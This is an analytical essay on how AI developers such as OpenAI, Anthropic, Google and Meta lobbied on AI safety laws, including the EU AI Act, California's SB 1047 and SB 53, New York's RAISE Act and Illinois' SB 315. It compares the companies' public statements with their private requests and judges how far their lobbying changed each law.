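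Freedom-of-information requests give a biased picture, because they produce only documents that were sent to officials and that the public body agrees to release. Campaigners also tend to ask about companies they already suspect. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, one request showed that Meta had sent EU governments 134 pages of proposed changes to the AI Act. The length shows how much effort Meta put into trying to change the law, but not how many of the changes would have weakened it.

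### OpenAI's white paper on the AI Act

The best-known comparison of public and private positions concerns OpenAI. In May 2023 Sam Altman told Congress that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems. He then toured world capitals and spoke repeatedly of the need for global regulation. A month later, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) published documents that TIME had obtained from the European Commission through freedom-of-information requests.

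Most of the lobbying in the documents took place in 2022. That June, three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels. According to the official record, they were concerned that the AI Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk. An anonymous Commission source told TIME that the employees did not explicitly ask for lighter regulation or say what good regulation would look like.

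In September 2022 OpenAI sent officials a seven-page white paper that was more specific:

- **General-purpose models.** OpenAI argued that GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT, was not high-risk "by itself", although customers could use it in high-risk ways. It was worried that the proposed wording would make all its general-purpose systems high-risk by default.
- **Realistic text and images.** One proposed amendment would have made a system high-risk if people could mistake its output for authentic human work. OpenAI wanted to drop the amendment and rely on another part of the Act, which required companies to label AI-generated content.
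- **Schools and employers.** OpenAI wanted exceptions for uses such as drafting job descriptions, or writing exam questions for a person to review.
- **Safety updates.** It asked for permission to change a system quickly for safety reasons, without a long official assessment first.

The last request is a constructive amendment, because a developer that finds a dangerous flaw should be able to fix it immediately. The labelling proposal counts as delay under the definitions used here. It would have kept a binding duty, but a much weaker one, since high-risk systems also need human oversight and traceable records. The request about general-purpose models would have left most of the work to customers, as Google and Microsoft also wanted. OpenAI argued for it partly by describing its own safety measures as "industry-leading", using its voluntary conduct as a reason for lighter duties.

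Perrigo's headline is fair, because OpenAI did ask officials to weaken the draft as it applied to OpenAI. It is less clear that the company contradicted itself. It wrote the white paper eight months before Altman's testimony and two months before it released ChatGPT. Altman asked for licences for the most powerful systems, while the white paper was about GPT-3 and an image generator. Someone could sensibly want to license a future model that can design weapons and still think a program for drafting job advertisements needs no special rules.

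Altman had also criticized the Act publicly by then. In the same month as his testimony, he told reporters in London that he had "a lot" of criticisms of it and threatened to leave Europe. Anyone who read both statements would have known that he wanted regulation in general but disliked this version of it.

Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, criticized the white paper. He said that OpenAI asks politicians to regulate it and boasts about its safety measures, but refuses when somebody proposes making those measures the legal minimum. This is a better criticism than the accusation of a secret lobbying campaign because it can be tested against later bills and doesn't depend on when OpenAI wrote the document or who was meant to read it. OpenAI replied that European policymakers had asked for its views and that the draft had changed a great deal since. A spokesperson also said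 that the company supported a late change creating a separate category for "foundation models", which had binding duties of its own, though fewer than those for high-risk systems. That support doesn't establish whether OpenAI's lobbying caused the change.

### OpenAI's statements and its record on specific bills

On September 9, 2026, Chris Lehane, speaking for OpenAI, called for mandatory national safety requirements. A company's response to specific bills is the best test of such a call, because supporting regulation in general doesn't commit it to anything.

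| Rule | What OpenAI said | What it did | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, 2025 | It had not opposed the bill | Asked the state to accept a voluntary federal agreement as compliance | Only in the narrow sense that it did not ask for the bill's defeat |
| Illinois' SB 3444, 2026 | It did not support the limit on liability | Had testified for the bill, whose main feature was that limit | Poorly |
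| Illinois' SB 315, 2026 | In July, it favoured independent audits | Had supported this bill, which requires them, by late May | Yes |
| An extension of SB 53, August 2026 | Reporting rules should cover models still in training | Asked California to make the change | Yes |
| National rules, September 2026 | They should be mandatory | Endorsed four California bills, but no specific bill in Congress | Yes in California; untested in Congress |

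The two poor matches are the earliest. OpenAI's behaviour has moved closer to its public statements, and its public statements have become more specific.

New evidence could explain part of this. OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 a month after the Hugging Face attack, which the law's reporting rules had not covered. The attack is the most likely explanation because the request fits it so closely, but OpenAI also faced a Senate inquiry and bad publicity, which gave it other reasons to appear cooperative.

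The incident can't explain OpenAI's support for SB 315, the Illinois audit law, because that support came about two months earlier. Lehane says a jump in AI capabilities changed the company's view, and the jump may have been visible inside OpenAI before July. But SB 3444 was failing in May, and law professors and Anthropic were attacking its liability limit. OpenAI may have backed SB 315 because it was persuaded, because it had lost, or for both reasons.

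Lehane could have endorsed a bill in Congress in September, such as the FRONTIER Act. OpenAI may have had good objections to the details. Still, a company that supports national rules in principle hasn't yet accepted any particular duty. Its position will be clearer once Congress is close to voting on a bill and OpenAI has to say yes or no. (This record leaves out Greg Brockman's donation to Leading the Future, which he made personally.)

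OpenAI signed the voluntary White House accord three weeks after calling for mandatory rules. These positions are consistent, because a company can promise something now and support a law that would later require it. OpenAI would contradict itself if it later cited the accord as a reason not to pass such a law.

### When words and conduct agree

Anthropic's public statements on preemption matched its lobbying. In June 2025 its CEO, Dario Amodei, argued in the New York Times against stopping states from regulating AI. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company also lobbied against the proposed moratorium while Congress was considering it.

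A company that opposes regulation can be just as consistent. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, publicly criticised the EU's approach in 2023. Meta lobbied for exemptions for openly published models and later refused to sign the Code of Practice. In 2025, Google, Meta and OpenAI all asked the White House for federal rules to override state ones, in submissions that the government published.

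A company whose private conduct matches its public statements is candid, but it may still oppose safety requirements. A legislator may prefer an open opponent to a supposed ally who privately asks for exceptions, because the legislator can at least answer the opponent's arguments.

An apparent change of position can also be a response to a change in the bill. Anthropic became more favourable to SB 1047 after legislators made some of the changes it had asked for, so its two letters could differ even if its view stayed the same.

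### Scorecards

Reading every letter is slow, so journalists and legislators may rely on scorecards that summarise each company's record. The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that organised the Pause Letter, published a lobbying indicator in July 2025 as part of an index that grades AI companies on safety. The indicator covers seven companies and three subjects: the EU AI Act, US state laws, and preemption. An AI safety advocate produces another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, which tracks which bills the companies support.

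Both are useful for finding documents, because they link to many of the original letters, but they are less reliable as summaries. The Institute, citing TIME, reports that in 2023 OpenAI asked EU officials not to impose strict obligations on models like GPT-4 and tried to delay transparency requirements and limit its liability. But OpenAI sent the white paper in 2022, before it released GPT-4, and Perrigo mentions no request to delay transparency rules or limit liability. OpenAI had proposed relying on the Act's labelling rule for transparency.

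The two scorecards also classify Amodei's August 2024 letter about SB 1047 differently. The Institute calls it "cautious support". AI Lab Watch counts Anthropic as neutral, because Amodei wasn't certain that the bill's benefits outweighed its costs, and complains that many people think the letter was more supportive than it was. Either label is defensible, so readers who care about the difference need to read the letter.

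Blank entries are another problem, because a reader who treats them as good conduct will rate the most secretive companies highest. Nine of the Institute's 21 entries contain no information, including all those for the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. DeepSeek may lobby in a country that publishes fewer records, or in a language the compilers didn't search. For Elon Musk's company xAI, the only evidence is a public post in which Musk supported SB 1047, although the indicator is meant to measure lobbying.

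The Institute fills other gaps with the views of trade associations. Its entries on New York's RAISE Act treat objections from CCIA and a group called Tech:NYC as evidence against Google and Meta, but cite no letter from either company. Membership alone doesn't prove that the companies agreed with these groups' objections.

At least eight of the articles the Institute links to have web addresses with a tag showing that someone reached them through ChatGPT. The compilers probably used it to search for sources. That doesn't make the sources wrong, but a search tool can miss documents, and it is another reason to check each entry. (It is also slightly awkward in a report card on OpenAI.)

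AI Lab Watch's summary dates from about September 2025, so it doesn't include OpenAI's support for SB 315 or its later calls for regulation. It also leaves out state AI laws that its author considers irrelevant to safety. It suggests that the large companies avoided publicly opposing the EU AI Act, which is hard to reconcile with Altman's remarks in London or LeCun's criticism.

Both scorecards come from people who want stricter rules. The Institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI. AI Lab Watch's author thinks SB 53 and the RAISE Act are too weak to make much difference, though he says he gives weight to more optimistic experts. He also calls OpenAI's SB 53 letter deceitful, but the letter can't establish an intent to deceive. These aims don't make the linked letters less authentic, but they affect which laws the scorers count and whether they treat a request for changes as opposition.

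Scorecards can also make one piece of evidence look like several. The Institute supports its entry on OpenAI and the AI Act with Perrigo's investigation and a Verge article published the same day, presumably about the same OpenAI documents. Wei and colleagues also cite Perrigo when they write that companies are less supportive of regulation in private. These three citations are therefore probably not independent confirmations.

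## Has the opposition changed the laws?

Legislators weakened several safety requirements between 2023 and 2026, usually after AI companies had asked for similar changes. A scorecard can show that a company objected to a bill, but not that the objection changed it. In one case the bill's author said he had taken a company's concerns into account. The evidence that companies influenced the outcome is weaker in the other cases, where governors, members of Congress and European governments may have mattered as much as the large American developers.

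### How to trace influence

Political scientists often use *process tracing*, in which they reconstruct a decision step by step and look for evidence of what caused each step. *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (Wang, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, applies it to the EU AI Act. For a safety bill, a researcher lists what opponents asked for and when, compares successive versions of the bill clause by clause, checks that each request came before the change, and looks for other possible causes.

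Suppose the invented audit rule first requires an audit every year, a trade association asks for one every two years, and the final law requires one every two years. The association may have caused the change. But the attorney general's office may have wanted the same thing because it couldn't read so many reports, or the sponsor may have written "every year" so that he would have something to concede in negotiations. The match between the request and the law would be better evidence of the association's influence if nobody else had made the request, or if the sponsor explained why he agreed.

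Any measure of a company's influence on a law should include the requests that legislators refused. A company that asks for twenty changes and gets two looks powerful to anyone who hears only about the two. Counting requests still misses some influence, because a legislator who expects a fight may write a weaker bill before anyone has asked for anything.

These are the main changes to explain:

| Law | Duty first proposed | Objection | Final text | Other possible causes |
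|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1047 | Certify a model's safety to a new state agency, under penalty of perjury | Criminal liability for judgement calls; an inexperienced regulator | No perjury clause and no such agency in the bill legislators passed | Academics and open-source developers also asked for changes |
| California, from SB 1047 to SB 53 | Yearly outside audits, and liability for severe harm | Premature, and a matter for Congress | Neither is in SB 53 | Governor Newsom's own doubts; letters from members of Congress; his expert group's report |
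| New York, RAISE Act | An independent audit and higher penalties | Trade associations opposed the bill as a whole | No audit, and penalties a tenth as large | A wish to match California; the threat of federal preemption |
| EU AI Act | Strict duties for all foundation models | Europe's own developers would fall behind | The heaviest duties apply only to the most capable models | French and German industrial policy; American lobbying; doubts about treating every model alike |

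### SB 1047 in the legislature

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for legislators, describes the bill as it stood in March 2024. Before training a very large model, a developer would have had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out that the model would have a "hazardous capability", such as helping someone cause mass casualties with a biological weapon. A developer that could rule this out would have had to certify so, under penalty of perjury, to a new Frontier Model Division. A developer that couldn't would still have been allowed to train the model if it had safeguards, such as the ability to shut the model down, and if no unreasonable risk remained.

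In May, trade associations opposed the bill in a joint letter published by the software industry's association (SIIA, 2024). They said they shared the bill's goal but thought the federal government was already addressing the issue. Their objection had little effect on the California Senate, which passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024).

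On July 23, Anthropic (2024) sent the Assembly a letter that is much more useful for tracing influence, because it listed specific changes. Anthropic mainly argued that nobody yet knew which safety practices worked. Its leaders had spent months drafting their own safety policy, and they found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product. Anthropic thought a state agency with no experience building models would probably do worse. It therefore wanted each company to write its own plan. The state would punish dishonesty before a disaster, and after one it would hold the company liable if a poor plan had contributed.

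The California Legislature amended *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) in mid-August and passed it at the end of the month. The table compares Anthropic's requests with the version that passed.

| Anthropic's request | Bill as passed |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Done, though an existing agency took over some of its work |
| Allow penalties before any harm only for dishonesty, failing to follow a plan, or imminent danger | Mostly done for fines on developers, but the attorney general could still ask a court to stop a violation |
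| Make the quality of a company's safety plan count when a court decides whether it took reasonable care | Done |
| Remove references to perjury | Done |
| Remove a requirement for uniform prices | Done |
| Treat a modified model as new only if the modification costs at least $10 million | Done, without a second test Anthropic proposed |
| Give companies 15 days to report an incident | Refused: the limit stayed at 72 hours |
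| Remove identity checks on large cloud-computing customers | Refused |
| Remove whistleblower protection for contractors' employees | Refused, though contractors no longer had to set up their own reporting systems |
| Remove a catch-all category of "other grave harms" | Refused |

On August 21, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and what it had proposed.

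There is direct evidence that Anthropic helped bring about the amendments. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said they took the company's concerns into account. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) quotes him as saying that they "addressed core concerns from industry leaders". Wiener had some reason to flatter a company whose support he wanted, but the timing and text of the amendments both fit what he said.

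His statement doesn't show which clauses changed because of Anthropic. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had also attacked the perjury clause and the new agency. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, attributes the changes to talks with industry, academics and open-source developers, and presents the $10 million threshold as a protection for open-source work. (Nathan Calvin was then at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, and had an interest in showing that they had listened to everyone.)

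Some amendments also made the bill stricter. Developers had to publish their safety plans and audit reports, with sensitive passages removed, instead of only sending them to the state. Auditors had to follow binding rules and could be fined for knowingly misrepresenting something important. Removing the price rule did not reduce safety. The change that weakened safety most removed the power to fine a company for a dangerous practice before it caused harm or an imminent threat, which matters when the harm could be a mass-casualty attack.

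### Could developers have gone to jail?

Opponents' claims about criminal penalties varied in accuracy. The start-up investor Y Combinator organised a letter saying that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener called this "categorically false", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. Andreessen Horowitz claimed more narrowly on its website that a developer who misrepresented a model's capabilities to the new agency could go to jail for perjury.

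The narrower claim was fair at the time, because the bill required a certificate under penalty of perjury and lying in one could be a crime. Y Combinator's version was wrong. Perjury requires knowingly making a false statement, and failing to foresee a misuse doesn't meet that requirement.

In a letter to Wiener on August 2, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) accepted that perjury must be wilful, but argued that executives would have to guess at the size of unlikely disasters and might face prosecution for leaving one out. An honest omission would not have been perjury, because it would not have been wilful. The firm's better argument was that lawyers would tell companies to list every conceivable risk, which would make the certificates less informative.

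It was less careful about which companies the bill covered. It warned that at least three existing models already exceeded one of the bill's thresholds, but that threshold applied to the computing power used to retrain a model the bill already covered. The three models had used that much computing power in their original training.

The August amendments replaced the certificate with an ordinary signed statement. Calvin says the bill then created no new criminal liability, although existing law on giving false documents to a public agency still applied. The false claim about jail may have helped remove the clause, but legislators could have agreed to the change without believing that claim. Anthropic had asked for the same change on the grounds that the word "perjury" was unnecessary.

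Disputed claims can also spread when opponents cite one another. In *Lies and deception*, a critic's account of the campaign, Lovely writes that Representative Nancy Pelosi cited the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and several members of Congress who had made false claims about the bill, and that OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the members. If he is right, counting each of them as a separate opponent with separate reasons would overstate how much independent criticism the bill received.

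### The veto

Anthropic had refused to support the bill, but the amendments led it to think that the bill would probably do more good than harm. Google still opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further, Meta registered concerns, and Elon Musk supported the bill.

On August 21, OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter from Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer. He argued that chemical, biological and nuclear dangers are matters of national security that federal agencies understand better than a state does. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That was slightly unfair, because Kwon did object to California's attorney general and a state board enforcing safety plans. But he proposed no change that would have satisfied him. Amendments can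 win over a company that dislikes particular clauses, but not one that thinks the state shouldn't legislate at all.

The federal measures Kwon preferred were also weaker. They included voluntary commitments, as well as bills to fund research and support a testing institute. President Biden's executive order did require the largest developers to report safety test results to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

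Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. Opponents had asked for a veto, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce five weeks earlier. But the veto is harder to attribute to the companies than the August amendments are, because Newsom was also hearing from politicians in his own party. Several Democratic members of Congress had written to him on August 15. Four days later, in a letter to the speaker of the Assembly, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the amendments had improved the bill but still found "substantial problems" with its basic design. Newsom also had his own objection, and his veto message mainly criticized the bill for singling out models by their cost and size, whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings.

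These explanations overlap. Companies may have persuaded the members of Congress, which would make their letter partly the industry's work. The members may equally have reached their view on their own and given OpenAI something to quote. The opposition probably made the veto more likely, since a governor takes notice when leading companies in his state and senior members of his party want the same thing, but no public document shows that he would otherwise have signed the bill.

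### What SB 53 kept

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It keeps SB 1047's requirements that large developers publish a safety plan, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. It leaves out the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, the checks on cloud customers, and the audits. SB 1047 would have required the first audits in 2026. In August 2025 SB 53 still required audits from 2030, but legislators removed that clause before the final vote.

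If opposition caused Newsom to veto SB 1047, it also indirectly caused much of the change between that bill and its successor, SB 53, because Wiener had to write something Newsom would sign. Newsom's expert group is another possible explanation, since it recommended disclosure and Wiener largely followed its advice. But Newsom asked for the group's report as part of his response to SB 1047, so the report was partly connected to the fight over that bill.

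SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident. Anthropic had asked for exactly that period in a July 2024 letter, and legislators had refused it at the time. Such a specific match is better evidence that the opposition influenced the law than a general softening would be. Still, the letter was public, other companies may have wanted the same deadline, and nobody involved seems to have said where the number came from.

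Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and praised it for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in the earlier bill. This was consistent with most of what it had told legislators in 2024. But in its letter to Newsom that August, it had warned that transparency alone would let companies adopt very weak plans and face little more than public disapproval. It thought "harder incentives" were important and suggested stronger liability, private regulators or insurance, none of which are in SB 53. Anthropic may have decided that a modest law was better than another veto, which would be a reasonable compromise, but the law falls short of Anthropic's earlier standard.

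### The RAISE Act after the vote

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators pass agreed changes, and the final version became law in March 2026. New York governors often negotiate this way, which makes influence hard to trace because the important bargaining happens after the public hearings and votes.

The bill New York legislators passed allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, ten times the amounts in the final law. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says New York also originally passed an audit requirement similar to Illinois', but that New York's was "quietly stripped" after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry.

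Sources disagree about whether New York's law requires audits. The Springfield Business Journal reports that it requires a single audit, when a developer first becomes large enough for the law to cover it. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, states that New York doesn't require independent audits. *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Latham & Watkins, agrees that New York has no equivalent to Illinois' audits. The law firms are probably right about the final text, since their clients have to comply with it.

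It is plausible that the industry influenced the changes, because large technology companies were lobbying in Albany and a super PAC was attacking the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores. But the state's lobbying records don't show which changes any company requested, and NYU's centre doesn't name the company or official responsible for removing the audit.

Another possible explanation is that Hochul wanted New York's law to match California's SB 53, which doesn't require audits and which Newsom signed in September 2025, during these negotiations. She may have wanted companies to be able to comply with both laws, or wanted New York's to be easier to defend once President Trump ordered his officials to challenge state AI laws. But companies were also asking for consistent laws, so a wish to match California could itself be a result of lobbying. The final version still differed from California's law,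 because New York kept its shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

### Foundation models in the EU AI Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 with rules that depended on what a system was for. That approach didn't suit *foundation models*, large general-purpose models that other companies adapt for many uses. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, how to regulate these models became one of the most contested questions in the negotiations.

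Wang describes three periods. In the second half of 2022, officials looked for a way to include general-purpose models and made limited compromises. From December 2022 to June 2023, American companies lobbied hardest, yet the text became stricter. In the second half of 2023, the French developer Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha became much more active. France, Germany and Italy turned against binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. That December, negotiators agreed to put the heaviest duties only on the most capable models.

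Wang concludes that the European companies were pivotal. They had easier access to their own governments, which trusted their technical advice more than that of American companies. They could also appeal to "technological sovereignty", the idea that Europe should not depend on foreign technology. An official who might suspect Google of seeking lighter rules to protect its position could see the same request from Mistral as a chance for Europe to have a competitor to Google. Mistral's adviser Cédric O, a former French minister, probably also knew which officials to contact.

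The text softened only after the European companies and governments became involved, which supports this but doesn't prove it. ChatGPT alarmed many legislators just as American lobbying was increasing, so the rules might have become even stricter without that lobbying. American companies also kept lobbying until the end of 2023, and they wanted much the same thing as Mistral. For example, OpenAI had asked in 2022 that the Act not treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default, and the final Act put them in a separate category. But by then so many others had made the same request that the outcome is weak evidence of OpenAI's influence.

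Padeiro's master's thesis, *Lobbying in the European Union's AI Act* (2024), gives more weight to American lobbying. It examines how Apple, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft tried to influence the Council, where national governments negotiate. But Padeiro "assumes the existence and influence of lobbying" before trying to demonstrate its impact, so the thesis can describe how the companies lobbied but is weak evidence that they succeeded.

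The governments, unlike the companies, had votes in the Council, where four countries with more than 35 per cent of the EU's population can block a law. France, Germany and Italy have almost half the population, so they needed only one more government. They may also have acted for their own reasons, since France and Germany each wanted a national AI industry and might have protected one without any lobbying. Most likely, Mistral and Aleph Alpha gave sympathetic governments arguments and a national interest to defend, and the governments' votes forced the compromise. American companies benefited from the result, but their part in it is unclear.

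The three governments didn't get all they wanted either. Makers of the most capable models have binding duties to assess risks and report incidents, which codes of conduct alone would not have imposed. Every company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU needs a copyright policy, and most must keep technical documentation, so Wang overstates in writing that the Act merely encourages self-regulation for models below the top tier.

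### Illinois keeps its audits

Opposition from the industry has not always weakened safety laws, and Illinois's SB 315 is an example. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), legislators modelled much of it on the California and New York laws. They added yearly independent audits, which neither of those states requires. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the law also sets detailed rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, and requires companies to publish reports of the audits.

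Opponents stopped SB 1047's yearly audits in California in 2024, but yearly audits reappear in Illinois. The Illinois system for anonymous internal complaints also closely resembles SB 1047's, which included monthly updates to the employee and quarterly reports to directors.

TechNet, a trade association, objected to the bill's audits at a committee hearing in May 2026. Its representative Ninia Linero said that private auditors would be making "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, the Springfield Business Journal reports. That is a reasonable concern, but legislators kept the audits. Only five senators, all Republicans, voted against the bill, and the House passed it unanimously, according to the Daily Herald.

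NYU's centre describes the lobbying against the Illinois bill as fierce, but OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. That may be why Illinois kept its audit requirement and New York dropped its own. Legislators who were told that audits are impossible could reply that two of the companies facing them had agreed. The comparison is suggestive at best, since Illinois also acted a year later and could build on two existing laws. The attack on Hugging Face can't explain the difference, because it came after Governor Pritzker had signed the bill.

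Two California laws from September 2026 are milder counterexamples. OpenAI and Anthropic backed both SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate AI auditors but don't require any developer to hire one. The laws partly address TechNet's complaint about missing standards by creating some of them. But Illinois' first audits may begin before California's auditors have to register.

### Why did developers support these laws?

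The companies may have thought the laws were sound or too mild to matter, or they may have seen that public opinion had moved. Wang's approach helps test these explanations. It combines process tracing with *congruence analysis*, which compares what each explanation predicts with what happened.

Illinois's SB 315 is milder than SB 1047 in some ways. Under SB 1047, a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat could have cost up to 10 per cent of the price of the computing power used to train the model, or $100 million for a model that took $1 billion of computing power. The maximum for a first violation under SB 315 is $1 million, according to Latham & Watkins. The audits are also narrower. An auditor under SB 1047 would have had to consider whether a company took reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe. Under SB 315, the auditor checks whether the company meets its own standards,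 according to NYU's centre, so a company with a weak plan could pass.

But mildness doesn't explain OpenAI's choices very well. SB 53 was even milder, yet OpenAI supported it only after Newsom had signed it. Less than a year later, OpenAI supported a stricter law before the vote. A post on the blog anintent suggests that audits would only cost OpenAI money, while liability could threaten its existence. This fits OpenAI's earlier support for a liability shield in Illinois, though the post gives no evidence of the company's reasoning.

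Anthropic's support for audits fits its earlier views. In 2024 it named outside auditors as one way to regulate a fast-changing technology. It worried about the audits in SB 1047 because a state agency could issue binding requirements for auditors, the agency's roles interacted in complicated ways, and auditors would have to interpret the vague phrase "reasonable care". Under Illinois' narrower law, auditors don't have to judge reasonable care. This makes the law sounder by Anthropic's reasoning but also easier to comply with, so we can't tell from the company's support which mattered more. When Pritzker signed the bill, Anthropic called independent verification "an important step", according to StateScoop, but that fits both explanations.

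If companies were following public opinion, we would expect them to change their position when voters did. Yet most Americans already favoured AI safety rules in September 2025, a month after OpenAI had asked California to accept a voluntary agreement in place of the state's own rules. Voters may have cared more about the subject by May 2026. OpenAI may also have been responding to legislators, since a company gains little by fighting a bill that nobody in the House will vote against. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's support could equally have caused the unanimous vote, by leaving the bill's opponents with fewer allies.

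The political explanation best fits the timing of OpenAI's support for SB 315, which came as its preferred bill, SB 3444, was failing. A sincere change of mind is still possible. Support for the California auditor laws is little evidence either way, because a company could support laws that require nothing of it for almost any reason. Companies' responses to a federal bill overriding Illinois' audits would be more informative. A company that thinks the audits are sound should ask Congress to keep them, even if it could escape them by staying quiet.
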